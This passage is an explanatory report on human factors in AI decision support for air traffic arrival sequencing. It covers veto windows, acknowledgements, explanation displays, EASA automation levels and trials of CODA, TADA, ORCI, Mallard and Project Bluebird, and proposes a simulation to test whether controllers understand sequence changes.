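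A preview gives the controller time to prepare before a change takes effect. The CODA controllers wanted five or six minutes' notice of changes in the assistant's level of automation, and found three minutes uncomfortable. An arrival manager could give that much notice of a planned runway inspection but none of M2's slip, which nobody knows about until it happens. For a change like that, it can provide a preview only by delaying the new order.

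A short wait can still reduce the number of reversals controllers see. If the tool recalculates every six seconds and waits for a minute, it can drop any change that doesn't survive ten recalculations. In the example, the wait delays H2 by only about seven seconds, because H2 flies at 400 knots instead of 450 for one more minute, and it has a minute to lose anyway. When a runway is blocked, however, controllers need the new plan immediately.

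### Who acts next, and who has agreed

A sequence change can go wrong even when every controller has seen it, because each may expect another to act. After H2 moves up, someone has to cancel its speed reduction. If H2 is about to enter the approach controller's airspace, the en route controller may leave the cancellation to the approach controller, who may assume it has already been done. A label such as "En route: H2 normal speed by 10:06" would show who must act and by when.

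CODA's display has one column for the controller's tasks and another for the assistant's, and a participant suggested using the space between them for tasks awaiting a decision. The designers removed a third column, for unassigned tasks, after controllers questioned it. A sequencing display would have to show which person owns a task, not only whether a person or a machine does. Labels naming the owner take up space, and they must be updated when a flight is transferred, or they will name a controller who is no longer in radio contact with the crew.

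Requiring controllers to acknowledge each change shows whether they have responded to it, but can also become a burden. If a controller has 12 flights and each one's place or time changes every five minutes, the controller must acknowledge 2.4 changes a minute. At three seconds each, this takes 12 percent of the controller's time. Requiring acknowledgement only when a flight needs a new clearance would be more sensible.

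Pressing a button to acknowledge a change is also little evidence that the controller has understood it. In Skitka's experiments, telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors. A better acknowledgement would require a small decision, such as selecting which of H2 and M1 now lands first. The software could then catch a controller who had misread the list, but not one who had read it correctly and misunderstood the reason for the change.

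The designer must also decide what happens if the controller doesn't respond. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, reports that the sequencing assistant for the tower at Alicante automatically applies a proposed change if the controller does nothing. This saves work when the controller agrees, but it treats a controller who missed the message as if they had approved the change.

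An early version of CODA gave controllers five seconds to veto an action. Participants in the last workshop called this much too short, and said that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started on it. A single radio instruction and its read-back can take 10 seconds, so a controller could easily miss a five-second window while doing the job properly. If the controller does not respond to a proposed change in the landing order, it is usually safer to keep the old order, because crews are already flying to it. The main exception is when the old order has become unusable, for example because the runway is blocked.

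Telling every affected controller about a sequence change at once prevents two people from working from different versions of the list. A version number would also help, because a controller on the phone could say "list 37" and find out immediately whether the other person had the same one. These messages add interruptions, but the software can limit them by alerting only the controllers who have the affected flights or will receive them next. Controllers may still read the message at different times, so they should continue to use call signs instead of "number two" when they talk to each other.

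### Fewer late changes and clearer lists

The most direct way to reduce the number of sequence changes controllers miss is to make fewer changes, with a change penalty or an earlier freeze horizon. This reduces runway capacity. In the example, keeping the old order adds 3.6 seconds over about five minutes. If every group of four aircraft lost that much, an airport with 40 landings an hour would lose about one landing every two hours. That is a modest loss for sparing controllers a lot of rearrangement, but keeping a fixed order after a larger disruption would lose much more capacity.

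Veyrié and colleagues' design for CODA limits how often the assistant switches modes. The assistant needs a higher score to enter a more active mode than to stay in it, and the score must remain past the threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes. An arrival manager could similarly combine a change penalty with a waiting time.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for Mallard, an experimental agent for en route traffic. Once Mallard has resolved a conflict by moving an aircraft to the right, it may move it further right but not back to the left until the danger has passed. Applied to a landing order, the rule would stop H2 from moving repeatedly up and down the list, but it would sometimes be too rigid. If H2 moved up and then fell two minutes behind its original estimate, holding second place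 for it would delay the last landing by nearly a minute compared with the old order. A sequence manager would need the power to override the rule.

Training on how a list is sorted addresses the misunderstanding involving the Hold Window at Brisbane. Controllers need a briefing for each new display and another whenever a software update changes the sorting. Telling them the rule may not be enough. A better exercise would show them a list for which the likely interpretations give different answers and ask which flight is first in the sequence. Instructors should take the same test. A permanent heading such as "Sorted by cleared level" costs even less than training, and controllers can see it whenever they use the list.

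### TADA, ORCI and CODA in trials

TADA, the Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant, helps controllers achieve the arrival manager's sequence. According to CORDIS, it has three parts. The first calculates a proposed trajectory for each arrival, with waypoints, target times, speeds, levels and the distance left to fly. The second compares each aircraft's position with its trajectory and detects significant deviations. The third is the display, which shows the trajectories, alerts, when to issue the next clearance (the "time-to-act"), and the rationale for each trajectory.

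The time-to-act cue should help a busy controller who might otherwise turn an aircraft too late. It could also encourage omission errors, because a controller who gets used to waiting for the cue may do nothing when it fails to appear. If the rationale gives H2's new target time as the reason for a shorter path, but not why that time changed, the controller will understand the clearance but not the sequence.

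Controllers in TADA's workshops said decision support was the highest level of automation they would prefer for approach controllers and sequence managers. Decision support is level 1 on the scale in Europe's 2025 plan for modernising air traffic management. An assistant that made its own changes whenever the controller stayed silent would probably exceed that level.

By August 2025, TADA had completed one of its three validation exercises and expected to finish the other two by May 2026. No results from the later exercises appear to be public yet. SESAR JU's *TADA* page gives the project's end date as February 2027, so a final report may not be published for some time.

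The ORCI project on turns to final approach at Barcelona and Lisbon deals with the stage after the order is settled. It chose the two airports because their approach layouts are very different, and its predictions of the distance between aircraft were off by about 0.4 nautical miles on average, according to CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI*. Controllers called this a good starting point.

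An average prediction error of 0.4 miles matters on final approach. If the tool predicts a three-mile gap and the real gap is 0.4 miles smaller, the aircraft will be only 2.6 miles apart. A controller could add 0.4 miles to every gap as a buffer, but at 140 knots this would reduce the maximum landing rate from about 47 an hour to 41. Some errors would still exceed the buffer, because 0.4 miles is only the average. The tool can still be useful if controllers treat its prediction as a cue and continue to judge the gap on radar.

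CORDIS described trials with controllers as still to come. A more recent trade news brief, CAPA's *DLR validates energy optimised approach procedures*, mentioned that simulations had validated an AI spacing tool for arrivals at Barcelona and Lisbon. This is very probably ORCI's tool, because the airports and national air traffic control providers are the same. The brief gives no figures for workload, spacing or how controllers responded to the tool's errors.

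CODA has gone beyond design workshops and run a simulation with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that situational awareness and vigilance improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts in peak traffic. Workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers had to monitor the aircraft they had handed to the AI.

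These results are encouraging, but the group was very small. They are weak evidence for the workshops' advice on explanations because the prototype assigned whole flights to the AI instead of the routine tasks discussed in the workshops. The simulation also did not compare different amounts of explanation, so the improvement could have come from having fewer flights to handle.

### Replay for training, less detail for live work

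Mallard has the most detailed explanatory display among these designs. It follows written rules and controls simulated aircraft on fixed parallel lanes. When it predicts a conflict, it classifies the geometry and tries a ranked list of solutions. It simulates up to an hour of traffic after each solution, including cases where the wind changes, a pilot responds late or radio contact fails. If a solution creates another conflict, Mallard tries to resolve it, and backtracks if it cannot find a safe plan within three steps.

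The replay interface lets a controller move back and forth along a timeline of these decisions. For each conflict, it shows the classification, the chosen solution and the resulting changes to the plan. Kent and colleagues intend this for training and validation, and warn that so much detail would add unnecessary cognitive load in routine operations. Their live display would show the planned trajectories, the points where clearances are due, the clearances ready to issue, and any conflicts, along with suggested solutions. Controllers could choose to view the reasoning. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet evaluated them with controllers.

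Mallard accepts the first safe plan it finds, which may not be the best one. An accurate replay can therefore show why it rejected the solutions higher on its list, but should not suggest that the chosen plan was better than every alternative. The same would apply to a sequencing tool that searches only some of the possible orders.

A replay could teach the four-aircraft example well. An instructor would drag M2's estimate from 230 seconds towards 235, and trainees would see H2 jump when the estimate passed 231.4. They could then delay H2 by 20 seconds and see that nothing changed. The exercise would take several minutes in a classroom, and trainees would then understand the short message "M2 late" much better. Controllers would need another session if a software update changed the tool's objective or wake rules.

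### What the guidance and assessments demand

The FAA's *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is for human factors specialists, developers, engineers and programme managers. It focuses on designing decision support tools for air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance, including tools that issue alerts or recommend plans to resolve conflicts. Its recommendations bind developers only if the FAA writes them into a contract or another requirement. Good design could prevent some misunderstandings, but design guidance alone would not reveal that a particular controller had accepted a correct sequence for the wrong reason.

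Kirwan sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from roles and responsibilities to training and staffing. Each is a question that a design team answers with a justification. Of these, 13 concern explainability and 12 concern shared situational awareness. One question is whether the user has a mental model of how the AI performs each task, and another is whether users have seen examples of wrong AI advice during simulation training. The list comes from a research project, so nobody has to use it, although 51 of the requirements also appear in European regulatory guidance.

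These questions address the right problem, but the method depends on how well the team answers them. HAIKU's teams typically spent a day going through the list. One question was whether users trusted the AI without over-trusting it and had learned to recognise its malfunctions. The team answered yes, explaining that users knew they were working with prototypes. But it also noted that nobody had taught them to recognise malfunctions, so the answer to the second part should have been no. A team could just as easily record that controllers understood a sequencing tool without asking them to predict what it would do.

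The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, classifies AI systems by how much they do for themselves. Kirwan summarises its six levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Provides machine-learning support of a kind already in use |
| 1B | Assists the user's thinking, like advanced automation |
| 2A | Completes tasks when the user asks |
| 2B | Takes the initiative, carries out tasks and can negotiate with the user |
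| 3A | Runs the operation while a person oversees it and can intervene |
| 3B | Runs the operation with no possibility of human intervention |

A tool that only recommends a landing order fits EASA's level 1B. One that implements the order unless the controller objects is harder to classify, because it takes some initiative without negotiating. TADA's controllers used a different scale, so "level 1" can mean different things in different projects.

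Veyrié and colleagues describe the explainability provisions in the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in 2024. For level 2 systems, the concept paper covers shared authority, users' trust, and "operational explainability", meaning explanations suited to the person doing the job. Users should receive understandable, timely information about the system's behaviour, and developers should document how tasks are divided. At level 2B, the person and the AI must also maintain a shared representation of the situation as they reallocate tasks. The concept paper is advance guidance for developers, not binding law. A clear, timely explanation could meet these aims even if a controller drew the wrong conclusion from it, so developers would need to test controllers' understanding separately.

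Project Bluebird has built an examination for software agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project adapted it from a five-month course that the British provider NATS gives its trainee controllers. An agent can practise on about 30 exercises and then takes three half-hour tests that its developers have not seen. Instructors grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale and write reports, and a certified assessor makes the final judgement. The test does not cover communication or human factors, the two other subjects on which NATS grades trainees.

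In January 2025, the optimising agent Falcon passed only one subject, coordination, and the rule-based agent Hawk passed none. Hawk's developers then revised its logic, partly so that it would identify conflicts earlier, and in August it passed every subject except safety.

The assessor found no losses of separation by either agent, but marked them down for failing to ensure separation, because under the course's standard a clearance should remain safe if the controller gives no further instruction. An agent that sends two aircraft towards each other and turns one away later may therefore fail even if it keeps the required distance throughout.

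The grades seem reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and instructors agreed about as well on agents as on trainees. This is adequate for finding large weaknesses, but instructors may still disagree about borderline performances.

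UK law governs the course for human trainees, but an agent's grade has no legal force. No controller works with the agent during the examination, and the "human in the loop" is the instructor who watches and marks it. The examination would therefore also not detect a controller who accepts a correct order for the wrong reason. An agent could pass every subject and still leave its human colleague with a false idea of what it would do next.

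### A simulation that would expose the wrong reason

A suitable test would give controllers a correct order and then ask what they think caused it. Suppose H2's controller accepts the new order in the four-aircraft example but wrongly believes that H2 moved up because it was early. The controller may still give H2 faultless instructions, so the mistake would not show up in acceptance or traffic data, but two questions would expose it.

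| Question | Correct answer | Answer from a controller who thinks H2 was early |
|---|---|---|
| If H2 arrives 20 seconds later, will it drop back? | No | Yes |
| If M2 makes up its five seconds, will the old order return? | Yes | No |

The correct answers assume that the tool has no change penalty. A person who guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so the experiment would need several pairs of questions about different traffic. With four pairs, a person who guesses would have a 1-in-256 chance of getting everything right. Someone with a consistent false belief would do worse than chance, which distinguishes misunderstanding from ignorance.

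Thirty qualified controllers could each work simulated arrivals for two days while trained staff worked the neighbouring sectors. Each controller would encounter 40 unannounced sequence changes, 36 correct and four wrong. Every wrong change would conflict with other evidence, such as a crew calling itself "heavy" when the tool lists the aircraft as medium, or a storm detour that the controller has just approved.

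Ten controllers would see sequence changes without reasons. Ten would see reasons they could check, such as "medium behind medium, 77 seconds", and ten would see general reasons, such as "cuts total delay by 40 seconds". The third group would show whether an explanation raises acceptance just by sounding sensible, which MAHALO could not test. The first wrong change should come late on the first day, after many correct ones, because controllers who have seen the tool fail will watch for another failure.

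The researchers would score three things:

- **Prediction.** After some of the correct changes, they would pause the traffic and ask a pair of questions like those in the table. The questions should concern a slightly different situation, so that a controller cannot answer just by repeating the reason on the screen.
- **Clearance errors.** They would count every clearance that would lead to a loss of separation if the controller gave no further instruction. This borrows Project Bluebird's standard and produces far more data than waiting for actual losses.
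- **Time to detection.** They would start the clock when the contrary evidence became available and stop it when the controller questioned, rejected or corrected the change. Errors that nobody caught must stay in the analysis, since averaging only the successful detections would flatter a display on which most controllers noticed nothing.

Evaluators should also count how often controllers reject correct changes. A display that made controllers suspicious of everything would help them catch many errors, but they would also reject useful changes and have much more work. Eye tracking could help separate controllers who never looked at the contrary evidence from those who looked but gave it too little weight. The first group might need a better highlight, while the second would need a clearer reason or different training.

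With 40 wrong changes per display, the experiment would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50 to 80 percent. Detecting a rise from 70 to 80 percent with the same reliability would require nearly 300 wrong changes per display. Both figures are optimistic, because four responses from one controller provide less information than one response from each of four controllers. A tool that is wrong one time in ten is also much less reliable than any a control centre would use, so controllers would probably catch a larger share of errors in the simulation than at work.
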